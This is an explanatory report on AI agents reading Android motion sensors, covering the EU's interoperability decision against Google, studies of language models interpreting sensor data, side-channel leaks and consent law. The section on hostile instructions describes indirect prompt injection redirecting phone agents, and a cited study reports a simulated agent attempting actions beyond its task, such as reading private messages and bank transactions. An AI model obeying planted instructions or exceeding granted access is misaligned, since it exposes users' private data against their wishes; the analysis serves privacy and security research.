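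*ChatGPT is eyeing Gemini's job on Android* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports that users can make ChatGPT the phone's default assistant, but that in late November 2026 it could still only hold voice conversations and answer in text. The article also describes unreleased code in the app that points to much wider access. With the user's permission, ChatGPT would look up contacts, read recent calls, read and send text messages, and place calls. It would also read the screen, apparently taking a new capture for every question about it. OpenAI may never release these features.

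ChatGPT would control music through Android's notification access, a permission that covers more than the task needs. Notifications show which song is playing, but also message previews and delivery updates.

None of the code that Mehta and AssembleDebug published mentions motion sensors. But much of it consists of messages asking the user for permission, and reading the accelerometer requires no permission. The lack of such a message is therefore almost no evidence of whether an assistant reads motion data or is intended to.

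The table separates the types of data for the two assistants with the most detailed evidence.

| Data | Google's AI services, including Gemini | ChatGPT on Android |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Yes, including as a live feed | In unreleased code |
| App data | Photos, email and data that apps store on the phone | Contacts, calls and texts in unreleased code |
| Location | Yes, as a source for suggestions | Not mentioned in the published code |
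| Microphone | Yes, including as a live feed | In voice conversations |
| Motion sensors | Activity labels, according to RESONEO; the Commission names no motion sensor | Open to it as to any app; not mentioned in the published code |

### Will Android show what agents read?

Google is building a page in Android's settings that lists the AI agents on a phone. Mehta and AssembleDebug found it on 31 August 2026 in a test version of an Android 17 update (*Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, 2026). The page was empty because they had no qualifying agents. According to its description, it would show "agents that can access info or take actions within apps." Mehta and AssembleDebug expect it to include agents from other companies as well as Google's.

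That wording covers what agents do inside apps and doesn't mention sensors. It also describes a list of agents, not a record of what each has read, so a user could learn that an agent is installed and can reach other apps, but not, for example, that it read the gyroscope for three hours on Tuesday.

Google was preparing Android Halo, a status bar icon like the ones for the camera and microphone, which appears when an agent is working in the background. Triggs (2026), in *The more we learn about Android Halo, the more worried I become*, reports that agents will also be able to give progress updates and ask questions there. He found no documented way for users to choose agents from other companies, and no information on how long an agent keeps the emails and calendar entries it has read.

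The other feature is a new version of Android's Privacy Dashboard that tracks AI activity. According to Mehta and AssembleDebug, Google has started by logging data that leaves the Private Compute Core, a part of Android meant for AI processing on the phone. Such a log would be useful for built-in features like the sound labels. But an installed agent reads the accelerometer through the ordinary sensor interface, outside the Core, so the log might never include those readings.

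### What Google must open to rivals

The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that requires the largest platforms to give competitors fair access. The European Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 under this law is binding, though Google can challenge it in court. The Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) says users will start to benefit in July 2027, but Google's deadline is the release of Android 18 or 1 August 2027, whichever comes first. Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their wake words at the same time.

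The final decision covers 11 features, according to the Commission's own list, down from 13 in the April draft. Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis, *Keeping the Gate* (2026), says it covers 12 of the 13. The difference seems to come from a feature that let assistants retrieve information from Google's own apps. Wolters Kluwer still counts it separately, while the Commission now includes access to apps such as Gmail and Calendar under structured integration with apps. The other feature missing from the Commission's list is proactive suggestions. The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026) proposed letting any app contribute to these suggestions, but the final decision lets rivals build their own instead.

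| Feature | What a rival assistant gains | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | The user can open it from any screen | No |
| Wake word | The user can call it by voice, even with the display off | No |
| Central access to app data | It can search data that apps have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | It can use screen contents and sensor data to make suggestions | Yes |
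| Ambient data | Live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Structured integration with apps | It can carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | It can operate apps as the user would, in a separate window | Yes |
| System integration | It can change settings such as brightness | Yes |
| Android's on-device models | It can use models already on the phone | No |
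| Its own on-device models | They run under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | It can work while the user does something else | No |

The decision covers sensor data, but the Commission's explanation gives only location as an example under context-aware intelligence. The wording is broad enough to include an accelerometer. The decision rests on the principle that rivals get what Google's own AI services get. If those services receive activity labels or raw motion data from Android, a certified rival has a strong case for receiving the same data.

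Certification makes little difference to whether an assistant can read raw motion data at ordinary sampling rates. An assistant that Google refuses to certify would lose access to the label "walking" through the new feature, but it could still read the accelerometer like any other app.

The background feature could matter more. The Commission wants rivals to have the same access to background execution as Google's apps, but doesn't say how this affects Android's limit on reading sensors in the background. If Google's apps can read motion sensors in the background, rivals could demand the same access, and an assistant could then follow the user's movements all day without any on-screen sign.

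### What did Google object to?

Google first responded, in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, that phone makers already vet the assistants that get deep access, and that the decision gives outside apps the same access without this vetting. Kleidermacher and Liderman set out the objections in detail in August, with the support of 12 outside security specialists.

Kleidermacher and Liderman object most strongly to the treatment of ambient data. Google may require certification before an assistant can change the screen's brightness, but not before it gets a live feed from the microphone and camera. They are right that this is a gap, but they go too far in calling the access "hidden", because the Commission requires the same conditions for consent and awareness that apply to Google.

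Those conditions may be weak, though. According to ACT, the Commission wrote in its April draft that Google's own services benefit from "reduced consent processes and privacy indicators" for this data. Equal treatment would then extend those reductions to every rival. ACT would prefer to raise the standard for everyone, and the Commission's explanation doesn't seem to prevent Google from doing that, as long as Gemini follows the same rules.

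Kleidermacher and Liderman also say that users must be able to bypass certification and give an uncertified app powers such as screen automation. Scammers often talk people through changing their phone's settings, so they could talk them through this bypass too. Even an agent that isn't malicious can be dangerous once it has such powers. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user.

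Google also opposes letting independent bodies certify assistants. It wants the final say on approving, suspending and removing each one. Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that apps could qualify "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". But under Wolters Kluwer's reading of the measures, Google approves the certifying bodies, can revoke certifications, and can temporarily suspend an assistant if Google has consistent evidence of serious harm to users.

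By contrast, Wolters Kluwer worries that Google keeps too much control over its competitors. The five features that Google can restrict include most of what a rival needs to understand the user and act for them. Some of the conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are also hard to test. The Commission limits each assessment to four weeks and requires Google to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May. Much will therefore depend on how precise those terms are.

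In its response to the draft, Apple (2026) had argued that an app should get only the data it needs for the task at hand. The draft would have let any app receive a stream that included the phone's audio, screen contents, notifications, contacts and text messages, and send the data to the cloud. Apple suggested that an agent built into the operating system should handle requests from other assistants. A rival assistant could then get the user's flight departure time without access to the user's inbox.

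This would apply the logic of derived events to personal data in general and expose much less of that data. But it would put the platform's own agent between every rival and the user, and let the platform's owner decide which questions rivals may ask. Apple has an obvious interest in that outcome, since it fears that the Commission will try to apply the same measures to iPhones. Apple also doesn't follow its own principle with live motion data, which iPhone apps get without a prompt whether or not they need it.

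## What changes when the reader is an AI agent?

An AI agent gets the same accelerometer readings as any other app, and language models interpret them worse than small programs trained for the job. But an agent can easily combine the readings with other data and store them to answer later questions. Text it reads can mislead it, and its spoken answers can leak to other apps through the motion sensors. How much the accelerometer adds to the agent's other data depends mostly on which permissions the user has refused.

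### Can language models interpret motion readings?

Writing out the numbers is the simplest way to give a language model motion data, but it works badly. *SensingAgents* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used public recordings of ten people doing seven activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, with phones on the arm, wrist and belt and in their pockets. Each phone took 50 readings a second. A single language model given the raw numbers identified the right activity 30.2% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

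Accuracy rose when ordinary software did the arithmetic. In the full system, a separate copy of the model handles each body position and can use prepared tools. One tool measures how much the phone rotates, another counts how many times a second a movement repeats, and a third compares upward and downward pushes, which differ between climbing and descending stairs. The model then works from a short summary. If the copies give different answers, two more produce arguments, one for a moving activity and one for a still activity, and a final copy decides.

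| Setup | Accuracy on seven activities |
|---|---|
| One model, raw readings | 30.2% |
| One model, fewer readings and summary statistics | 50.5% |
| Full system without the prepared tools | 60.7% |
| Several models that write their own analysis code | 61.3% |
| Full system | 79.5% |

The choice of language model mattered less than the tools, with five models scoring between 73.4% and 79.5%. The full system also had several phones on the body, while a real agent usually has one. With the best model, the system took 55 seconds and about 62,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) for each two-second recording.

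Zheng and colleagues report that their system scored 79.5% on new people, compared with 70.1% for a conventional classifier trained on only one person. That classifier recognized its training subject's activities 98.4% of the time. In *More Features Are Not More Evidence*, Konak (2026) instead trained classifiers on many people and tested them on others. Using phone acceleration, these classifiers identified which of six activities someone was doing 89% to 91% of the time. The language model Claude Sonnet 5, given summaries of the same recordings and no examples, reached 33% at best, where chance is about 17%.

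One of Konak's classifiers used the same 32 summary figures that the language model received in one test. The figures therefore contained enough information to recognize the activity, but the language model couldn't use it. Konak also warns that language models may have encountered public sensor recordings in training, which would inflate their scores. That concern applies to *SensingAgents* too.

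*SenseAgent* (Zhao, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role. A trained classifier recognizes the activity, while the language model reads a report on how the new data differs from the training data and picks a way to adjust for the difference. The researchers tested this on four datasets, each with 6 to 12 activities, and scored it by macro-F1, which averages the F-measure over all activities.

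| What was new in the test | Classifier alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.773 | 0.770 |
| The phone's position or model | 0.656 | 0.687 |
| Both | 0.612 | 0.658 |

The improvement was modest, and there was none for new people. When fixed rules replaced the language model, the overall gain was only about an eighth as large, so the model did contribute something.

Training a language model on motion data also helps. In *AnyMo* (2026), general models given motion readings in a prompt scored well below a purpose-built model on 14 unfamiliar datasets. In *SetCon* (2026), a language model trained with motion data averaged 59.2% on activity recognition. It could also answer questions that a fixed list of activities doesn't cover. On simulated readings, it correctly answered 64% of questions about the order of movements and 46% of those about which part of the body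 moved, where chance is 20%.

These results are for telling activities such as walking and jogging apart, and they don't show that a model can pick out words. Walking is a slow, regular movement, while the attacks that recovered sentences needed more frequent readings and recognizers trained for that purpose.

An ordinary app with a trained classifier can outperform any of these language models. An agent could run the same classifier as a tool, but it would then only match the app. Using an agent does change how much expertise the task requires. *Position* (2025) argues that language models let more people infer private facts from innocent-looking data. Its examples are conversations and photos, which the models handle much better than motion readings.

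### Combining several kinds of data

An assistant may have access to a user's photos, calendar and location at once, and a language model can interpret all three. In *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) tested what a language model can infer from such data. They built an app, PRIVA-SEE, which 465 people in the United States installed on their own phones. It collected ten photos, contacts, calendar entries and the phone's current location. Language models on a university's computers then produced five inferences about each person.

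Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, and 31% somewhat or extremely inaccurate. About one in twelve inferences concerned a medical condition, and one correctly named a participant's attention disorder and their medication for it. Nearly a quarter were about either the user or someone close to them, so one person's permission also exposed friends and relatives.

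Some accurate inferences revealed less than others. One described a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income, which would fit many people. The researchers compare their result with the 24.4% accuracy of large data brokers on people's age group and gender. However, the brokers had to identify those two attributes, while PRIVA-SEE could choose which five inferences to present.

Seeing the inferences made participants less comfortable giving apps access to any of the four kinds of data. Comfort fell most for photos and least for contacts, which people were already reluctant to share. In a closing question, 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, and 28% said they would not. These are only intentions, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the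 extremely inaccurate ones, so accuracy in itself didn't seem to upset them.

PRIVA-SEE used no motion sensors, so its findings apply to them only by analogy. It shows how much a language model can infer from a phone's data. It doesn't show how much more a model can infer by combining sources, because the models analyzed each kind of data separately and a second step selected the results that were most sensitive, specific and likely to be accurate.

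*SensorPersona* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did combine them, and included motion data. The system recorded 1,580 hours of sound, motion, location, step counts and three other kinds of data from 20 people's phones over up to three months. Language models turned these recordings into lasting descriptions of each person's routines, preferences and social habits, for a personal agent to use as memory. Participants rated the descriptions 4.35 out of 5 on average, and some said the system had noticed traits they hadn't recognized in themselves.

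The accelerometer and gyroscope contributed little to these profiles. Yang and colleagues reduced the sensor readings to one of two labels, "still" or "moving". Most of the detail must have come from other data, such as transcribed speech and a list of businesses within 100 meters of the user.

Removing names from such data is not enough to protect people. According to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), combining facts can cause harm even when none of the original text leaks.

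An ordinary app can do all of this too, as PRIVA-SEE did. Radway and colleagues modeled it on what they expect advertising companies to do. But a game that asks for photos, contacts, calendar and location looks suspicious, while an assistant needs several of them to be useful, so users are more likely to give an agent the combination that makes a detailed profile possible.

### Keeping readings for later

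An agent with a memory can use today's data to answer a question that the user asks next month. The system built by Yang and colleagues keeps each conclusion about the user together with the dated events that support it. It gives the conclusion a weight

$$w = n\,e^{-d/30}$$

where $n$ is the number of supporting events and $d$ is the number of days since the latest one. If someone has been to the gym 12 times, the weight is 12 on the day of the last visit, 4.4 after a month without one and 0.6 after three months. A single new visit raises it to 13, so the system doesn't have to learn the habit again. It eventually deletes conclusions that get no new support.

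Keeping the raw readings would be a greater risk, because better software could extract more from them later. Someone who stored accelerometer readings from a speakerphone call in 2020 could have searched them for spoken digits then and might recover parts of sentences now. An accelerometer sampled at 200 Hz produces only about 100 megabytes a day at two bytes per number, so storage is hardly an obstacle.

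Where the agent processes the data also matters. Siam, Showmik and colleagues (2025), in *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition*, point out that server-based designs require sensitive data to leave the phone, and instead trained a smaller language model to run on the phone. Yang and colleagues store the finished profile on the phone but send anonymized data to language models in the cloud. Months of location data are hard to anonymize because few people share both a home and a workplace with someone else.

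Ordinary apps can also keep sensor readings on a server, as PayPal's fraud detection code does, but an agent has a broader purpose. A fitness app needs motion data to measure exercise, so a reviewer can ask whether it collects more than that. An agent is supposed to help with whatever the user asks next, so almost any reading might be useful. A rule that an app may collect only what it needs therefore restricts an agent much less.

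### Hostile instructions

An ordinary app handles sensor readings as its developer programmed it to, but an agent's actions also depend on the text it reads. This exposes it to indirect prompt injection, in which that text contains hostile instructions. *Not an A11y* (2026), which studies this problem on Android, explains that phone agents are exposed because they repeatedly read the screen and then tap, type or open apps on a real device.

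An attacker could in principle use this to obtain sensor data without any software on the phone. The agent would already have access, so the attacker would only need to get it to read some text. A user who had carefully checked every installed app would still be exposed.

But an attacker who wants accelerometer readings could get them more directly by publishing a game. Someone who redirected an agent would probably want emails, messages or payments instead. The risk of hostile instructions is therefore a stronger reason to limit an agent's access to those than to motion sensors. The risk matters more if the agent has stored months of readings or conclusions, because one successful attack could expose all of them.

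### What spoken answers reveal

When an assistant answers aloud, the phone's loudspeaker shakes the motion sensors, which another app can read. *StealthyIMU* (Sun, Xia and colleagues, 2023) used the readings to recover information the user had shared with the assistant but not with the other app. Its dataset pairs nearly 45,000 spoken replies from Google Assistant and Google Maps, covering 23 types of voice command, with the accelerometer readings each reply produced.

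The program got every private detail in a reply right about 85% of the time. It did best at identifying the city in replies about the local time, at 97%. It was right about 77% of the time for the name of a person the user was calling and 70% for the time of a reminder.

This is far better than the results for ordinary speech because the replies were predictable. The assistant used one of ten synthetic voices and phrased each type of answer in much the same way, so the program had to identify only the part that changed. Transcribing the whole reply first and then looking for the details got 68% of the words wrong and only 22% of the replies right.

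The range of possible answers was also limited. The test and training replies came from the same collection, which used 120 cities, 200 contact names and 300 tasks for reminders and alarms. Nearly all of these had probably appeared in the program's training data, and an unusual surname would be harder to identify.

The program also failed on most replies when the volume was below 40%. On a Samsung S8, it made at least one mistake in 13% of replies at 400 readings a second, 63% at 200 and 84% at 100. Android's default cap of 200 readings a second would therefore have kept most replies from leaking completely, but more than a third still would have.

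Repeated replies can make up for errors. In a test that lasted a month, the program identified the user's city from a single reply 71.7% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of getting it right at least once in $n$ replies is

$$1 - (1 - 0.717)^n$$

which is 92% for two replies and 99.8% for five. Sun and colleagues report almost exactly these values, so they probably calculated them from the formula instead of counting correct answers. The real figures may be lower, since a program that misses a city's name once is likely to miss it again.

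Spoken directions revealed where people drove. Sun and colleagues recorded more than 500 miles of real trips and used a program to match the street names and turns to a city map. On average, the program recovered about 63% of a route, and 80% of its distance errors were within 30 meters. In one example, it combined ten trips home and located the user's address to within 11 meters. The program had to learn each city's street names in advance.

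Today's assistants are harder targets because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Sun and colleagues didn't try to extract details from the 11 types of reply that had no fixed form. Today's assistants are also more valuable targets, because an agent that reads email and messages can read out information far more sensitive than a weather report. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on such an agent.

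Changing the voice could prevent this leak, but denying the agent access to the accelerometer wouldn't, because a different app reads the sensor. Sun and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies from the replies and added a faint low tone, which cut the program's success rate to about 5%. Thirty listeners rated the altered voice almost as highly as the original.

### Does the accelerometer tell an agent anything new?

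An agent that already has the screen, microphone and location may learn almost nothing more from an accelerometer. It doesn't need vibrations to work out what a caller said if it can hear the call, or turns and bumps to find a route that GPS records. *PriMobiBench* (2026) cites earlier research that found images give AI models many clues about a person beyond obvious identifiers, and a phone's screen is full of such clues. Yang and colleagues' profiles also support this argument, since they needed little from the motion sensors.

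The argument can be made precise. Let $S$ be a private fact, $C$ the data the agent already has and $A$ the accelerometer readings. If $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about $S$ in bits, the information that the accelerometer adds is

$$H(S \mid C) - H(S \mid C, A)$$

Suppose the user is equally likely to be in any of 120 cities, and let $S$ be the city. Without any other data, the uncertainty about $S$ is 6.9 bits. An agent with access to location already knows the city, so the accelerometer adds no information about $S$.

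The answer is different if the user has refused location access. If a program identifies the city from one spoken reply 71.7% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other cities, 2.8 of the 6.9 bits of uncertainty about the city remain. The accelerometer has supplied the other 4.1 bits against the user's wishes.

The same applies to other permissions. The table shows what the sensors could partly replace.

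| Access the user refused | What permission-free sensors may still reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microphone | The other person's words on a speakerphone call | High volume; few whole words in sentences at 200 Hz |
| Location | Repeated routes, types of place, streets in spoken directions | Earlier trips, maps or training for that city |
| Calendar or contacts | Reminders and names that an assistant says aloud | Predictable replies and a familiar set of names |
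| Screen | Some typed digits, and which app or website is open | Recordings from the user or from similar phones |

The accelerometer reveals the most additional information about users who have denied an agent the most permissions. If a user refuses access to the microphone and location, the agent can still use the accelerometer to infer some of what they wanted to keep private, without a permission prompt. It reveals little more about a user who has already granted the agent access to everything else.

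Many permissions are also limited in time or scope. A user may share their location only while the agent is open, or let it capture the screen for a single question, but an agent with a visible background service could keep reading the accelerometer after that access ends. The accelerometer could also pick up traces of typing that a full view of the screen misses, since a password field usually shows only dots but each tap on the keyboard tilts the phone.

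## Should these sensors need consent, as location and the microphone do?

Asking users before any app reads the accelerometer would achieve little, because most people don't know what the readings can reveal and many approve prompts without much thought. Asking only about high-frequency readings, background readings or an AI agent's access would mean far fewer prompts. European law already appears to require consent for some sensor uses that phones allow without a prompt.

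### The case for asking

Whether an app needs permission to read a sensor depends on what the sensor was built to measure, and supporters of consent think this is the wrong test. Someone who refuses an app the microphone wants to keep a conversation private, whichever sensor the app uses to listen. That refusal protects them less when the app can pick up speech through the accelerometer, which needs no permission.

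The principle that access should follow what data can reveal has to account for how likely an inference is and how much harm it could do. Otherwise phones would have to ask about everything, which is unworkable, since even the battery level reveals something about the owner's day. What the accelerometer can reveal about typing and gait is a good reason to protect it. Live speech in the room is a poor reason, since nobody has recovered words from it with an accelerometer.

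People rarely know about these inferences, and they object when they find out. In *Information Leakage through Mobile Motion Sensors*, Crager, Maiti and colleagues (2017) surveyed 484 smartphone owners in the United States. They showed participants an 83-second video on how motion sensors could help someone track a location, infer what a person types, eavesdrop or recognize a phone. Most participants had been unaware of each of these risks except location tracking, which the researchers suspect many confused with GPS.

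In the same survey, 86% said they would be upset or very upset if an app collected private information without authorization. This is weak evidence about motion sensors, because almost anyone would object to that, whatever the sensor. More usefully, 42% explained their ratings by writing that an app should ask first, though the word "unauthorized" in the questions may have prompted that answer.

### The case against asking

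Many apps use these sensors harmlessly, so a general prompt would appear often. Participants in the survey by Crager and colleagues had downloaded about 24 apps on average, and about 42% of the popular apps tested by Long and colleagues read a motion sensor or the magnetometer on the newer phone. At that rate, a typical user would see about ten extra prompts. That is tolerable if each app asks once, but websites would add more. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* gives the example of a page that lets people clear a form with a gesture, where a permission prompt would make little sense.

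The stronger objection is that people don't read prompts. *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk* (2026) summarizes research showing that Android users largely ignored the permission lists that early versions displayed at installation, and that simpler lists didn't improve their understanding. After Android moved to prompts during use, people still struggled to make informed decisions and later regretted many of the permissions they had granted. One person interviewed for *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* never reviewed the list, explaining, "I have no other choice to be able to use the app".

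A prompt can even make things worse. *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) points out that once a user allows access to sensitive data, an app can use it for several purposes. If a user lets a step counter read the accelerometer, the phone may treat that as approval for everything else the app does with the readings.

Few people can judge what they would be approving. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* reports interviews with 60 people, none of whom worked in or studied mobile sensor security. They imagined entering a PIN in a banking app while a game with access to 25 sensors ran in the background, and rated how much each sensor worried them. Half rated the sensors before and after reading a short description of each one, and the other half only after. Both groups gave motion sensors low ratings, and the descriptions made little difference.

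Participants worried more about the camera and microphone than about motion sensors. The researchers think this doesn't match the real risk, because their attack used motion data to pick the right PIN from a list of 50 on the first try 74% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. But they also cite an attack that combined the microphone with the gyroscope and scored 94%, so it was reasonable to worry about the microphone.

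Participants were also more worried about the sensors they knew best. The rank correlation between familiarity and concern was 0.61 in the first group, both before and after the descriptions, and 0.48 in the second. Unfamiliarity may help explain why there has been so little public pressure to restrict the accelerometer, though the correlation doesn't prove that knowledge causes concern. One participant recognized the accelerometer and gyroscope by name from shopping for phones, but believed they never used either sensor.

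Even when people can read the data, they struggle to predict what can be inferred from it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people in the United States short texts and asked which personal facts, such as age or income, a language model could infer from each. Participants did only slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite a text to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time. People have even less basis for predicting what can be inferred from accelerometer readings.

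### Would a better prompt help?

These studies suggest that showing people what software can infer from a sensor works better than explaining what the sensor measures. After seeing what PRIVA-SEE had inferred from their phones, 21.5% of its users said they better understood what their data contained, and 14% what companies could infer from it. Radway and colleagues therefore recommend that permission prompts describe the privacy consequences of sharing data. Apple already makes developers give a reason in their prompts, but those reasons mostly describe the benefits.

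A prompt for the accelerometer could follow this advice by warning that the app might pick up some of what a caller says on speakerphone. Nobody seems to have tested such a prompt. It would also have to make clear that the attack is rare and difficult, or it would scare people away from ordinary games.

People still approve things they never asked for, even when the prompt is clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 attempted actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or bank transactions. Each participant used one of three methods to control the agent.

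| Method of control | Share of the seven extra actions blocked |
|---|---|
| The user decides on every action | 59.6% |
| A model approves some actions and the user decides on the rest | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance: "allow", "ask" or "never" | 39.6% |

The rules did worst mainly because people avoided committing themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. The groups were small, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later than the other participants. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between setting rules and deciding on every action was statistically significant.

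For motion sensors, the relevant comparison is with no prompt at all, and this result still favours a prompt, even an imperfect one. Without any control, all seven extra actions would have gone ahead, while people who decided on every action stopped about six in ten. However, Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and "read private messages" is much easier to judge than "use motion sensors".

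### When do people accept inferences?

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* describes a tool built to draw conclusions about people from their own ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences. They were mostly curious rather than upset, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable.

People's comfort with an inference depended on whether it was surprising as well as whether it was intrusive. Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were intrusive but expected. Even among the 166 inferences that people considered accurate, they thought 23 were not useful for the system to know.

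Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act for the user. Some participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the AI company but not with the others.

Participants wanted different controls for different problems:

- They wanted to correct or remove an inference that was wrong.
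- If it was right but private, some wanted to keep it and limit who could use it.
- They wanted conclusions drawn from a single task to expire afterward.
- Several wanted to approve sharing with outside companies, or each action that an outside tool took.

The researchers warn that approving every action could become an unreasonable burden.

The participants were familiar with AI, tended to be young, and had typed all the source material themselves. People don't choose to tell an assistant how they walk, so conclusions drawn from motion data would probably surprise them more. These conclusions would also be harder to check. Participants used the original chat messages to spot the tool's mistakes, but a user who disputes a conclusion about their gait would have only a long list of numbers to check it against.

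### What does the law require?

The consent rule in the EU's ePrivacy Directive, best known for cookie banners, covers more than cookies. According to Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines to clarify scope of EU cookie notice and consent*, Article 5(3) allows "access to information already stored" on a user's device only if the user has received clear information and consented. The exceptions are access solely for transmitting a communication and access strictly necessary for an online service the user has explicitly requested. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, stresses that the rule applies at the moment of access, whether or not the information is personal.

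The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, issued guidelines on the scope of this rule in 2023 and revised them in October 2024. The guidelines expand on an earlier opinion about device fingerprinting (EDPB, 2024). The legal commentary *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (Mondaq, 2023) calls the board's interpretation of "storage", "information" and "access" very wide. The board's chair named local processing among the techniques the guidelines discuss, according to *EDPB provides clarity on tracking techniques covered by the ePrivacy Directive* (EFDPO).

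Interpreted this broadly, the rule would cover accelerometer readings, because the phone holds them in memory at least briefly before an app sends them to a server. An app that analyzed the readings on the phone and sent only its conclusion might need consent too. The guidelines give the regulators' view, and a court could interpret the rule more narrowly.

The exception for requested services distinguishes between uses that Android treats alike. A racing game needs the accelerometer to let the player steer, so its developer doesn't have to ask for consent. Marketing code that reads the sensors to match users with advertisements does nothing the player requested, so its owner would need consent. Fraud detection is harder to classify, because a payment company can argue that a safe payment is part of the service. A company that needs consent has to ask for it even though Android shows no prompt,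 and it can do so on its own screen.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. Sensor readings linked to an account clearly qualify. Readings without a name can also qualify if someone could use them to single out a phone by its calibration or a person by their gait. Conclusions about a person are personal data too, even if they are wrong. A company doesn't always need consent to use personal data. It can rely on other legal grounds, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's interests.

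The GDPR is stricter about sensitive data, including health, religion, sexual orientation and biometric data used to identify someone. Using such data requires explicit consent or another specific exception. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because it indirectly reveals sexual orientation. In 2024 the court treated online orders for pharmacy medicines as health data, even when it is only probable that the buyer will take them.

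By this reasoning, an app that infers from someone's gait that they may have a neurological illness is processing health data. The legal requirements are less clear for raw readings that could reveal an illness but that nobody has analyzed for that purpose. If that possibility alone were enough to make data sensitive, most of the data on a phone would qualify.

Some US states also protect inferred health data. Washington State's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, covers health information that a company derives from other data, including by machine learning. It also covers gait patterns that contain identifying information. A company must get consent to collect such data unless it needs them for a product or service the person requested, and it generally needs separate consent to share them.

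The table compares how these rules would probably apply to three uses of motion sensors. Android doesn't show a prompt for any of them.

| Use | EU law | Washington's law |
|---|---|---|
| A game lets the player steer by tilting the phone | No consent if the game needs the readings | Doesn't apply |
| Marketing code recognizes a phone | Consent | Probably doesn't apply unless the code identifies the owner's gait |
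| An app infers an illness without the user requesting it | Consent to read the sensor, and usually explicit consent to infer the illness | Consent |

The legal rules depend on what a company does with the readings, and a phone can't track that once the readings reach a server. So the law can require more than the phone does and still be hard to enforce.

The EU may soon change its rule. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would put the reading of personal data from devices under the GDPR and keep the old rule for other information, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. EDRi objects that splitting the rule would create overlapping and inconsistent tests. A company that reads motion sensors would have to decide whether half a second of accelerometer readings is personal data before it knew which rule to follow.

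According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed on their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data. They would also let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the ground of legitimate interest, without consent, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026). That could make it easier for an agent's developer to analyze readings it already has. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, so the text may still change.

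### Between a prompt for everyone and none

GrapheneOS has a switch for each app's sensor access, which it leaves on by default. This default doesn't break apps or interrupt users, but the switch protects only people who know they need it. The user studies suggest that few people do, so such a switch is a good addition but a weak main defense.

Asking for consent only for fast or background readings looks much better. Few popular apps declare Android's high-rate permission, so if Android turned it into a prompt, only about one in twelve people with 24 apps would ever see it. The prompt would protect the readings most useful for transcribing sentences, but not the slower ones that can reveal some typing and routes.

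A prompt for background reading would appear more often, because 12% of the popular apps read sensors in the background. Someone with 24 apps would see about three. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* warns of a game that keeps reading the sensors while the user enters a PIN elsewhere, and the prompt would cover that case. The paper objects to blocking background access altogether because fitness trackers need it, but a prompt would let those trackers continue. The prompt wouldn't stop an app from reading the sensors while it is on the screen.

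App stores could also reject apps that have no good reason to read a sensor, such as a book reader that records the gyroscope at startup. They would have less control over how companies use the readings. Radway and colleagues note that Google relies on developers to describe how they handle data, and that Apple can't verify what happens on a developer's servers either.

A visible log would show users and researchers which apps read the sensors, for how long and how fast. Apple's App Privacy Report already does something similar for protected data, although it records, for example, that an app accessed the photo library but not which photos. Few people would study such a log regularly. In the survey by Crager and colleagues, 51% of participants wanted a notification every time there was a risk, and only 2% preferred to check for themselves, though 42% also said excessive notifications would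 be annoying. The log would mainly help a few determined people catch companies that collect too much.

### Is an agent different from a game?

The case for requiring consent is stronger for an agent than for a game. A player who refuses to let a tilt-controlled game read the accelerometer can't play it, so the player has little real choice. An agent can still answer email and book a table without raw motion readings, so its developer would find it harder to argue under EU law that the readings are strictly necessary.

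Most people will have one or two agents and dozens of other apps, so they would also see a prompt for agents rarely and might give it more thought. The stakes are higher too, because an agent usually has a reason to keep the readings and other data to combine them with.

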